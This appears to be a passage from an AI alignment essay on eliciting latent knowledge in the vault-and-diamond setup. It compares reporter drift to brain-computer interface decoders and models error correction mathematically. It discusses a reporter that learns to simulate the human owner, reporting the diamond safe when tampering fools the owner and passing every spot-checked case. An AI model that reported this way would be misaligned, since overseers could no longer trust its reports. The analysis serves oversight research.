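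A vault's owner can do the same for questions they understand. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the owner finds it on the pedestal, the owner can correct the answer. But if a plan fools the owner and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, the owner has no reason to correct it. A brain–computer interface has to recover what its user *intends*, and the user is the authority on that, whereas ELK requires a fact about the world that the owner may be mistaken about. A method that inferred the right answers from the owner's behaviour, as PRI-T infers targets, would recover the owner's beliefs and train a human simulator.

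Developers can run last month's version of the vault's predictor on today's input, which isn't possible with a brain. They can therefore match old and new states exactly, episode by episode. With a brain, engineers usually have to align the overall statistics of two different days.

Pun and colleagues detect when a decoder needs attention by comparing the distribution of neural activity in each minute with activity recorded while control was good. When they also included the decoder's output, the difference correlated with cursor error at 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. The method requires no knowledge of the user's intentions, so developers could compute a similar score for a vault's latent states and use it to decide when to refit the reporter.

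Such an alarm could miss some changes. If an update swapped the roles of two variables with identical statistics, the overall distribution would stay the same, but the reporter's answers would become wrong. The alarm would also go off when robbers tried something unusual, even if the reporter was still accurate.

### Corrections that never stop

The Thought Assessors in Byrnes's model can follow a changing cortex because their corrections never stop. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each step corrupts a share e of the right answers, and corrections repair a share c of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers settles where the two balance:

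wrong share = e / (e + c).

If e is 1% and c is 10%, the share of wrong answers levels off at about 9%. In the uncorrected chain, 63% of answers were corrupted after 100 steps, and practically all of them eventually would be.

Byrnes's Assessors also learn from their own later predictions. This resembles a chain in which each reporter labels data for the next, except that the Assessors usually receive a measurement in the end. Some facts about a vault also come out late. For example, if a stolen diamond turns up at an auction, developers can correct every answer about the night it disappeared.

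Tampering that never comes to light provides no such correction, so c is zero for questions about it unless someone investigates independently. If investigators examined 1% of the wrong answers between updates and repaired only those, half of the answers to such questions would still be wrong in the long run. The error rate would fall further only if the corrections also improved answers that nobody had investigated, but the human simulator can pass every investigated case without improving on the rest.
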